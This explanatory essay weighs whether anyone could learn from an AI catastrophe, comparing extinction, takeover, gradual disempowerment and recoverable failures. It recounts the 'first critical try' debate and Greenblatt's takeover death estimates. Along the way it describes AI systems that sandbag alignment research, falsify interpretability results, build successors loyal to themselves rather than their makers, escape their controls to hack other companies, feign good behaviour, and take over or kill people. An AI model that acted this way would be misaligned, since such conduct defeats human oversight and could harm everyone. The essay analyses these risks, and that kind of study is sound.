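# Would anyone be left to learn from an AI catastrophe, and which bad outcome is most likely?

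## The two questions and the outcomes they concern

People have made aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines safer largely by finding out why earlier ones failed and changing the designs or rules to make the same failure less likely. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether this method would still work after the worst things AI might do, since it needs survivors who have some say over what happens next.

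In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), published an essay called *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory. He says the year could just as well be 2035 or 2040. The question makes sense only if somebody is around to ask it. Somebody is in most of the bad futures Barak goes through, such as those where a few people use AI to seize power or authoritarian countries gain the upper hand. But he also retells the story of Sable, an imaginary AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That story ends with an Earth on which humans cannot live, so nobody would be left to ask what happened. Barak finds it much less realistic than some other scenarios.

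The two questions are how much an AI catastrophe would leave of people's ability to look back and learn from it, and which bad outcome is most likely. Together, the answers affect whether building AI, watching it fail and fixing it is a workable way to proceed. It is workable, though it could do great harm, if the most likely catastrophes leave investigators alive and in charge. If the most likely catastrophe leaves no investigators, the approach works for earlier failures but not for the one that matters most. An outcome that is bad enough also deserves attention even if it isn't the most likely.

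### What looking back requires

Retrospection means finding out after an event what caused it, in a way that could guide later action. It was possible after Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons at Bikini Atoll in 1954 and got 15. The fallout killed people (how many is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The physicists were able to investigate afterward and found that they had wrongly treated lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, as inert.

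Five conditions held after Castle Bravo, and retrospection needs all of them:

1. Someone is alive.
2. The evidence survives.
3. People are free to interpret the evidence, and able to.
4. They have the power to act on what they find.
5. There is a next time to which the lesson applies.

Learning from an AI catastrophe requires more than survivors, and each of the other conditions can fail even if nobody dies. The evidence, for example, may be unreliable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain through two years of accelerating AI progress. At one point, the company's researchers catch their AI giving them false results from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. They suspect that the finished research would have exposed the AI's real aims. A company in that position has plenty of records but no good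 way to tell which to believe.

People can also lose the ability to interpret evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He describes a scenario in which AI is still weak at everything except persuasion. In this scenario, persuasion tools have made public life so tribal that nobody can get AI companies or governments to take the risk seriously, even though the facts are all available.

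Learning from a catastrophe requires a later chance to apply the lesson, which is the easiest condition to overlook. There is no such chance if the damage is permanent or, less obviously, if the next AI system differs so much from the last that the lesson no longer applies.

### Four bad outcomes

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the clearest example.

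In a takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of their developers and everyone else. What they then do with people is a separate question. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction "seems unlikely". It adds that, on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone. This seems less odd when the concern is learning from the catastrophe, because survivors of a takeover would still lack the power to act on what they learned.

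Disempowerment means that humans are alive but can no longer steer what happens to them. A takeover that leaves survivors causes it suddenly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could also happen gradually, without any AI plotting a takeover, as companies, governments and cultures come to rely on AI for work that only people used to do. They define disempowered people as those "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the process as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

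Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good deal of wealth and the economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. After relative disempowerment, historians might still live comfortably and write an accurate account of how humanity lost control, but their readers would be unable to change the situation.

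A recoverable failure is a serious AI failure after which people can still investigate and change course. Even an engineered pandemic that killed millions would count if the survivors could work out the cause and act on it. A milder example has already happened. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began escaping their controls inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon got onto the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation showing that the episode had been much worse than the first announcements implied, and people could still use what they learned.

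A warning failure, more commonly called a "warning shot", is a recoverable failure that comes before a possible irreversible one and shares some of its causes. Barak argues against the idea that safety researchers might do more good by leaving today's models less safe, because "we cannot control how harmful the next 'warning shot' would be".

The table compares the four outcomes on the five conditions. It lists each outcome as an end state, although one can lead to another. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

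| Outcome | Someone alive | Evidence survives | Free and able to interpret it | Power to act | A next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Perhaps, with no human to read it | No | No | No |
| Takeover with survivors | Yes | Uncertain; AI systems control the records | Only as far as the AI systems allow | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Probably | In part; AI may shape what people believe | No | No, if it is permanent |
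| Recoverable failure | Yes | Enough of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are true by definition. If people could act effectively after a takeover on what they had learned, they would have regained control, and the event would belong in the bottom row. The entries about evidence and interpretation are guesses about how such a world would work, and a reasonable person could fill them in differently. Nothing in the table indicates how probable each outcome is.

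### Could AI systems do the looking back?

Humans may not be the only ones able to investigate a catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, drawing on an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, write that the swarms of agents loose in the summer of 2026 coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and "systematically investigate their own mortality". If that description is fair, AI systems have already done something close to looking back on their own failures for their own benefit.

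In *AI 2027* the same thing happens with higher stakes. OpenBrain's most advanced system, Agent-4, has different goals from the ones its makers wanted. It deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. Meanwhile it works out how to build a successor that will be loyal to it rather than to OpenBrain. Agent-4 would have strong reason to study how OpenBrain's training failed to give it the intended goals, so as not to repeat the mistake. The lesson would be real, and AI systems would have the power and another opportunity to apply it.

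None of this would protect any humans, because in these cases the people the safeguards were meant for are powerless or dead. Cityview (2025), a Des Moines newspaper, quotes the scenario's darker ending, in which Earth-born civilisation has a glorious future, "but not with us". Such a civilisation might keep good records of how humanity ended.

By contrast, when people use AI to help investigate a recoverable failure, people are still the ones learning from it. AI is a valuable tool for this, provided that people can check its findings and remain free to act on them.

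### Takeoff and the point of no return

How much people can learn depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years. Forecasters use different starting points. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, count from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In *AI 2027*, this takes from March to December 2027. *AI 2027* also describes it as plausible that events would go up to about five times faster or slower, and at the slow end the same period would last years.

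The same group revised its forecasts in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

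The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Kokotajlo argues that this is the date to worry about, and that it could fall years before AI visibly rules anything. Suppose one laboratory has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them not to. The AI takeover itself might take years, but in his view the outcome would already be settled. In another of his examples, only fairly weak AIs spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the techniques for keeping them safe, and they make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible.

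Because people who talk about AI timelines often mean different events, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz drew up a list of what the clock might be counting down to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the time until:

1. someone develops an AI system with some particular set of capabilities;
2. AI has some given impact on the physical world;
3. the point of no return;
4. AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans functionally out of the loop;
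5. AI has visibly taken over and is clearly in charge;
6. every one of us is physically dead.

The order is not fixed. In Kokotajlo's persuasion case, the point of no return comes while humans still do all the AI research. The most important point for retrospection is that loss of control and death are separate events, and there may be a long interval between them. People living in that interval could have the evidence and the time to study it, but they would lack the power to act and would have no second chance to apply what they learned. They might not know there was anything to investigate, since an accident inquiry normally begins with an accident, and passing the point of no return need not look like one.

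Mowshowitz grants that humans will probably lose control gradually, but still thinks it useful to speak of a point at which it is lost. Kokotajlo goes further and allows that a gradual loss may have begun years ago. Mowshowitz contrasts loss of control with death ("Dead, on the other hand, is dead"), which is not vague in this way.

### Three meanings of a forecast

The mode is the most probable outcome in a given list of outcomes. The median is the value with half the probability on either side of it. The mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability.

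The mode and the median of a forecast can differ a good deal, and readers confuse them. *AI 2027* was named for its authors' mode, the year they thought most likely for the arrival of AI with general human-level ability. Their medians were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to the page to prevent misunderstandings.

The Redwood Research notes describe the share of people who would die "in expectation" from a takeover. This is a mean, so it may not show how likely it is that anyone would survive to learn from the catastrophe. An expected 25% could describe a takeover that is certain to kill a quarter of humanity and leave the rest alive, or one with a one-in-four chance of killing everyone and a three-in-four chance of killing nobody.

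Outcomes such as extinction and takeover are categories with no natural average or halfway point, so "the most likely outcome" has to mean the mode, which can change with how someone divides the possible futures into categories. It also depends on what one assumes has already happened. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Barak thinks the arrival of advanced AI will more likely than not go well, but if it has gone badly, his guess is a "hot mess", a pile-up of many causes with no single one to blame.

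## The view that the worst failure allows no second attempt

Barak's "hot mess" would leave people to argue over who caused it. Other writers start from a failure that nobody survives, or that the survivors can do nothing about. Their view is older than the worry about AI, and much of it comes from thinking about nuclear weapons and other ways humanity might end.

### Where trial and error stops working

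The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people learned to handle danger by trial and error. Poisonous foods, hostile tribes, epidemics, earthquakes, car accidents and Chernobyl all belong to types of disaster that have happened many times. Even the worst of these left humanity as a whole able to carry on.

With an existential catastrophe, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." The usual method, which he calls reactive, is to see what happens, limit the damage, and learn from experience. He wants people to be proactive instead, which means spotting new kinds of threat and paying for precautions before anyone is hurt. People are likely to be bad at this because they have never seen such a disaster, so their fear of it probably doesn't match the danger.

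Bostrom returned to the point in *Existential Risk* (2013), where he says that we would have to "get our precautions sufficiently right the first time", which he calls a tall order. Few institutions can manage that consistently, and a botched attempt could do harm. Governments might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or cuts to civil liberties, which he thinks could easily increase existential risk overall. The argument shows that waiting for the disaster is hopeless, but not that foresight will do better.

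Bostrom claims only that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe and then correct course. He accepts that people can learn from lesser disasters. In 2002 he noted that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the chance of a species-ending one, but added that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. In 2013 he allowed that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might some day push people to act, and called this "the worst possible way for our minds to be concentrated".

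People have faced at least one decision of this kind. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, there was some concern that it might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first existential risk that humans made. Ignition turned out to be physically impossible, but a risk depends on what people know at the time. No full test could settle the matter safely, because the test itself might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists went ahead. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were badly wrong about lithium-7. If the physicists in 1945 had been wrong about the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to investigate the mistake.

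In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) also concludes that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error", since they allow no second chances. He too includes outcomes other than extinction, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a world stuck in a failed state "with no way back".

This view goes back to the nuclear age. In the 1950s the philosopher Günther Anders argued that people could now make things whose effects they were unable to imagine, so ordinary fear no longer protected them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas contrasted evolution, which takes small steps and can withstand countless mistakes, with modern technology, which takes large steps and cannot. The American writer Jonathan Schell wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that if we lose the nuclear gamble, "neither we nor anyone else will ever get another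 chance."

Schell also argued that people must treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty, because a fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. This much stronger claim doesn't follow from there being no second chance. Having no second chance means people can't manage the danger by learning from failure, but it doesn't settle how much they should give up to avoid it. By Schell's arithmetic, people should give up as much to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as to avoid a 50% chance.

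*The Fate of the Earth* compares two disasters in a thought experiment. In the first, a nuclear war kills most people but leaves a few million on a habitable planet. In the second, a substance sterilises everyone but does them no other harm. Nobody in the second case dies early, but the species ends when the last generation dies of old age. That generation would have scientists, records and decades in which to establish what the substance was and who released it. They could learn a great deal about the disaster, but humanity would have no second chance to apply the lesson.

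### The argument applied to AI

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI powerful enough that it would kill everybody if its goals were wrong. People can make plenty of mistakes before then. He expected that people would eventually solve alignment if they had unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard technical problems.

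In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a gap between before and after. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

The book compares this to launching space probes. In his review of the book, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers could only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and they seem to have failed to anticipate something, which cost more than a hundred million dollars. But as Adler says, a space agency can pay for another attempt.

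The argument has five premises:

1. **Capability.** At some point developers will run an AI system, or several together, that could take control of the world from humans and keep it.
2. **Motives.** Current training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its developers want.
3. **Motives.** An AI with other goals would have reason to take control once it could succeed, and little reason to reveal this sooner.
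4. **Learning.** Developers can safely watch a method fail only on systems with no real chance of taking control. Once a system has that chance, a failure costs them the power to use what they find out.
5. **Learning.** What they learn from the weaker systems will not be enough to make the method work on the first system that could take over.

Someone can accept that there will be a critical try but doubt that it will fail. Anyone who thinks that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would seize control, and that nobody could reverse this, already accepts that the failure would be final. To expect the failure, they must also think that training gives AI systems the wrong goals and that nobody will learn enough from weaker systems to fix this.

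Bensinger and colleagues support the capability premise with AI's record in board games and protein structure prediction, where it spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before going far past it. They see no reason for progress in general ability to stop at the human level either. The record is good evidence that AI can become much better than people at many things, but it is less certain that this would give AI the power to take control and keep it.

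The premises about motives are harder to support with a track record. Bensinger and colleagues argue that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing which it will have is not reassuring. They compare this to a lottery in which most tickets lose. The comparison is fair only if training resembles drawing a ticket at random, but developers are at least trying to give the system good goals.

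The reason to doubt that they can is an analogy with evolution, which Adler takes from the book. Natural selection favoured people who liked food dense in fat and sugar, so a taste for ice cream makes some sense in hindsight. But nobody could easily have predicted from that selection pressure that people would prefer ice cream frozen rather than melted. If training shapes an AI as loosely as evolution shaped us, its goals will have similar quirks that nobody chose.

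Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the analogy with evolution is weak because people deliberately shape training, whereas evolution had no goal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests animal breeding as a better comparison. If someone bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he expects they would probably have both traits across the range of behaviour humans now show. He thinks the breeding would plausibly stop working at some level far beyond present human abilities, so the comparison is less reassuring about systems after the gap than about those before it.

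### Losing control is enough

None of the five premises involves anyone dying. An AI could take control and keep it by killing everyone, but the argument works just as well if it does so any other way. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, says that developers must align an AI before it is able to kill them "or, separately, to resist being aligned". An AI that only prevented people from ever changing its goals would still deny them a second attempt.

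Bostrom defined his category to include such cases. He calls a risk "terminal" if it destroys its victims or permanently cripples them. His examples for a single person include a life sentence in prison, where the prisoner can work out exactly what went wrong but can no longer make use of the lesson.

Switching from extinction to loss of control makes the argument easier to defend in one respect. As Adler reads the book, its case for extinction depends on the AI's goals being best served by a world without thriving humans. Loss of control only requires the AI to prefer that people don't overrule it, and that preference would help with a very wide range of goals. The argument would also hold whether a takeover killed few people or nearly all of them, which estimates disagree on.

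In another respect, the argument is harder to make for a takeover with survivors than for extinction, because survivors might take back control. Anyone who says that such a takeover would be final has to explain why the survivors could never find a weakness, why the AI systems would never come into conflict with each other, and why no AI would ever hand some power back. These explanations may exist, since an AI much more capable than people could plan for all of these possibilities.

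Rapid change alone can cause a milder form of the problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly accelerates change, "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error". People would still be alive and in charge, and they would learn from their mistakes, but too late. More time would fix this, but it would not fix a failure that leaves nobody in charge.

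### Learning how to learn

James Burton, of Goldsmiths, University of London, extends the case against trial and error in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*. He borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's distinction between solving a problem and getting better at solving problems of that type. Bateson called the second deutero-learning, or learning to learn.

An air crash investigator who finds out why one aircraft came down learns about that aircraft. Over many crashes, investigators have also learned how to read wreckage, which instruments to trust and what an aircraft should record in flight, which makes every later inquiry quicker. Bateson thought that all living things do something similar because errors are harmful, and a habit that covers a whole class of problems saves them from having to fail at each one.

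The habit comes from earlier failures, though, and humanity has not yet had an existential catastrophe. Burton argues that people therefore cannot learn from such events by trying, failing and adjusting, and cannot build up the general skill that usually comes from having done so many times. They need the benefits of that skill without the experience behind it, which he calls "a problem of third-order learning".

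Burton presents this as a challenge but does not say it is impossible to meet. People already have abstract reasoning and logic from a very long history of learning to learn, and he wants them to use these warily. Habits of thought save effort partly because people do not examine them, so a habit that suits ordinary risks could mislead people about extraordinary ones without their noticing.

How far to accept this argument depends on how broadly we define the class of problems. Events that end human history have no past cases to learn from, but there are thousands of cases of complicated machines failing in ways their designers didn't foresee, and engineers have become very good at learning from them. Bostrom's wording is milder than Burton's. He says only that we "cannot necessarily rely" on institutions that grew up around other risks. So it matters a good deal whether a dangerous AI would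 resemble the AI systems people have already seen fail.

### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano thinks earlier experiments and failures will resemble the critical try closely enough for people to learn a lot from them. He says AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", quite possibly in an abrupt coup, and he accepts that alignment has to work on the critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing this with the quite different claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand.

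He says that researchers in 2022 could already study toy models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding the inside of an AI that they could not yet meet. He also denies that developers' methods will have to work across one enormous jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training and correcting a system as its abilities gradually increase. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks people will be able to check much of that work, since in nearly every field checking an answer is far easier than coming up with one.

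Christiano's most interesting disagreement with Yudkowsky is about deception. Yudkowsky had argued that many problems will not show up early, and that one of them, an AI that behaves well to fool its developers, could hide the others. Christiano replies that researchers can study this problem in advance too. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever else they have learned, but if they succeed, they can see the remaining problems and work on those. On this account, the hidden problems add little to the danger, because the outcome depends on whether researchers solve deception.

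The reply is a good one, but it assumes that researchers will know whether they have solved deception. If a laboratory catches its system lying, retrains it, and sees no more lies, it may be unable to tell whether the system has stopped lying or got better at it. The toy models would help only if a method that catches lies in a toy also catches them in a system that knows about the method.

Christiano sees a different weakness in his own position. People usually settle technical disputes when their failures become impossible to ignore. An aircraft that keeps crashing does not sell, so its makers have to find out why it crashes. He expects companies to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will "force us" to solve it until too late. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific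 one much less. Researchers could learn what they need to know, and companies could still go ahead without them.

### Whether the conditions differ in kind

Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that tests on weaker systems yield information, but they argue that such tests leave out the decisive condition, which is that the AI really has the option of winning. They ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. To be careful, you first make him mock dictator of a town to see if he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him the whole time and could beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

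They argue that tricking an AI into believing it could take over, to see what it would do, works only if the AI is dumb enough to fall for it. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from having built one yourself and knowing in detail how it works. Researchers could instead try to read the AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more intelligent, and nobody would have tested the theory on an AI that could really take over.

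They compare the situation with Newtonian physics. In their example, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws could point to many successful predictions, but the delivery would still fail because the laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small oddities, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the laws couldn't explain. A regulator would need great courage to refuse permission for the delivery on those grounds.

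Mercury's orbit was visible from Earth, so evidence that the theory was incomplete did exist on the safe side of the gap. But the scientists lacked a reason to take it as seriously as it deserved. If AI is similar, weaker systems will contain hints of what goes wrong in stronger ones, as Christiano expects, and people will probably dismiss them, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Barak objects to the idea that there is a gap at all. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) he calls the book's viewpoint "binary" for drawing a sharp line between superintelligence and everything before it, when he thinks reality is much more continuous. He may well be right about how abilities grow, but a quantity can rise smoothly and still pass a point at which its effects change. In a nuclear reactor, the number of neutrons that each generation passes on to the next can rise by tiny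 amounts, but past a certain value the reaction grows out of control. Adler uses this case to make a different point, which is that nuclear engineers know that value exactly, while nobody knows the corresponding line for AI. Gradual progress would help by giving people more systems to study close to the line, but they would still have to guess where it was.

Another way around the problem is to catch a failure early and switch the system off before it can escape. Adler relays the standard reply, that the scheme for catching failures then has to work the first time. He is torn, because it seems to him that such schemes should add some safety, but he would not want to bet so much on them. His hesitation seems right, since a backup can be worth having without being perfect. If alignment and the off switch each fail half the time, for unrelated reasons, disaster follows in a quarter of cases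 instead of half. The risk would be higher with an AI clever enough to defeat both, because the two failures would no longer be independent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn even from failures they survive. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another of the book's online supplements, they recall the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component. They traced the probable cause to silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation, close to a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, the company retrains it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. They compare the companies to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but never worked out that mercury was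 poisoning them.

This is an objection to how companies work now, and better tools could weaken it. It also doesn't depend on the gap, since it would apply even if every AI failure were survivable. It adds a reason to doubt that people will learn as much as they could from failures such as the 2026 escapes at OpenAI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which shares the book's outlook, finds it "quite plausible" that no lesser disaster will prompt an adequate response.

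The supplement on the gap brings the two sides closer by conceding that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and strong theories. Before the critical try, those theories can come only from systems that are safe to study. So the comparison with Bob shows that good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence, but not that people can't come to understand Bob. Christiano shows that there is much to learn, though he doesn't show it will be enough. He writes that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", which seems a fairer summary than confidence either way.

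More research might settle how hard these problems are, but perhaps not in time. In 2016 another researcher proposed to Yudkowsky that they at least agree to treat the difficulty as an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) answered that he was nervous about whether their difference would be "testable before the mission-critical stage". For example, simple learning systems might misbehave, and the other researcher might say that greater predictive power would fix the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that even if this was right, the world might end first.

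## The view that a takeover would leave survivors

AI systems that took all power away from people would not necessarily kill them. In his Redwood Research notes on deaths from an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He guesses that it would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but he builds the guess from separate parts, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the total changes.

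Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, also seem to focus less on extinction than they used to. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) lists some developments that might explain this, such as alignment looking more promising. She also finds sociological explanations plausible and is unsure how much the shift should change her mind, so the shift is weak evidence that people would survive.

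Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if the AIs acquired their power by trading with people and mostly kept their side of the deals. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover, so people could live through a takeover, have grandchildren and die of old age in a world that he would count as an extinction. He also counts people as dead if the AIs change them, without informed consent, into people with wildly different preferences, so an AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would have caused extinction. The same applies to people whose brains the AIs scan into computers against their will, unless those people would accept this on reflection.

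### How people would die

Many people might die in the takeover itself. An AI might kill them to improve its chance of winning, or of staying in power afterwards. Weaker AIs would have more reason to do this, since they have more to fear from people. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would gain from causing something like a pandemic. But an AI that needs human allies for a while might do better by killing few people.

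Greenblatt is partly persuaded by the record of human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's population. Readers of the notes objected that people who lead coups want subjects to rule over, and an AI wouldn't. He replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens. Another reader pointed out that such rulers still avoid mass murder, because it brings sanctions that stop them from selling their minerals. The readers' argument seems stronger, since human coups are restrained largely by the plotters' dependence on other people.

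Greenblatt also argues, without relying on coups, that an AI that can build up its power gradually gains little from killing people early, which would make the outcome less predictable and provoke a stronger response. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs kill people only when doing so hardly affects their chances of winning.

He thinks industrial expansion is the cause most likely to kill everyone. AIs with full power might build on such a scale that they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, even without wishing anyone harm. He thinks this would kill everybody by default if the AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive.

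AIs might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so an AI could develop odd preferences about humans in particular. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that thought its goals over would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive now.

### Why a tiny preference might be enough

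Greenblatt is optimistic that humans would survive an AI's industrial expansion because sparing them would barely slow it. He estimates that keeping humans physically alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. An AI that plans to use the resources of many galaxies over a very long time would probably lose well under a billionth of what it will eventually have, so it would need only a very slight motive to spare people.

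An AI that took over might spare people because training left it caring about them a little, or because others might offer it something in return. If it expected to meet aliens, it might keep humans alive in case the aliens wanted them. It might even strike bargains with parties it could never contact, where each side does its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. Philosophers call this acausal trade.

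An AI with only a very slight motive to spare people might still boil the oceans and keep humans alive in shelters. Such a motive would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might give the AI a real advantage. Preventing those deaths would take a much stronger preference for human survival.

Even against industrial expansion, Greenblatt describes three situations in which a slight motive would fail:

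- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it wants. Impatience might also make a takeover less likely in the first place, because such an AI would care less about a distant prize and be readier to accept a deal.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and cannot coordinate. Any one of them that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources to its rivals.
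- The AI means to keep people alive but never gets round to it. Human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would be cheap.

### Where the 50% comes from

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs have at least a slight motive, and about a 20% chance that it isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for a 30% chance that AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources, and for the possibility that they don't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

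| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average |
| Active hostility | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The notes give no method for combining these figures. If the causes are independent, the chance of extinction from at least one of them is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22%. Adding the three figures gives 24%. Greenblatt's total is about 25%, which is close enough given how rough these guesses are.

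In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die. That adds roughly another 26% of humanity (0.75 × 0.35), bringing the overall average to about 50%. The 35% is also fairly consistent with the death rates from the separate causes. Excluding the extinction cases, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and hostility perhaps 3%, so someone who faced all three would have about a 64% chance of surviving.

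In the discussion under the notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that second figure also refers to expansion alone, as it seems to, the same multiplication gives a total extinction risk of about 32%.

He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He put the chance that trade would motivate them to do so at about 75%, provided that they care about such trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. His estimate therefore depends heavily on trade with beings that may not exist. If only the AIs' own caring counted, with a 35% chance that they care and an 80% chance that caring is enough, most people would have only a 28% chance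 of surviving the expansion.

A reader on Redwood Research's site accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought that any training good enough to make an AI value people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. If 15% replaces Greenblatt's 85% and nothing else changes, industrial expansion kills most people about 88% of the time. Nearly all of their disagreement comes from this one estimate, for which neither has any direct evidence.

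### Whether caring slightly would save anyone

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. He calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by letting the Earth keep its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which is the same share of his wealth and which Arnault won't give you.

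This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. But Greenblatt's claim also includes a motive for sparing them, however small. Most people regularly decline to give a stranger $77 but would be horrified at the idea of killing one to gain $77. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would have any such scruple.

Horses are a more hopeful comparison, since they survived losing most of their economic use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts the example but says horses are still around because some humans like them. An AI would also spare humans if it liked having them around more than whatever else it could make from the same matter. But nobody knows how to give an AI that preference, and Soares sees this as the alignment problem again.

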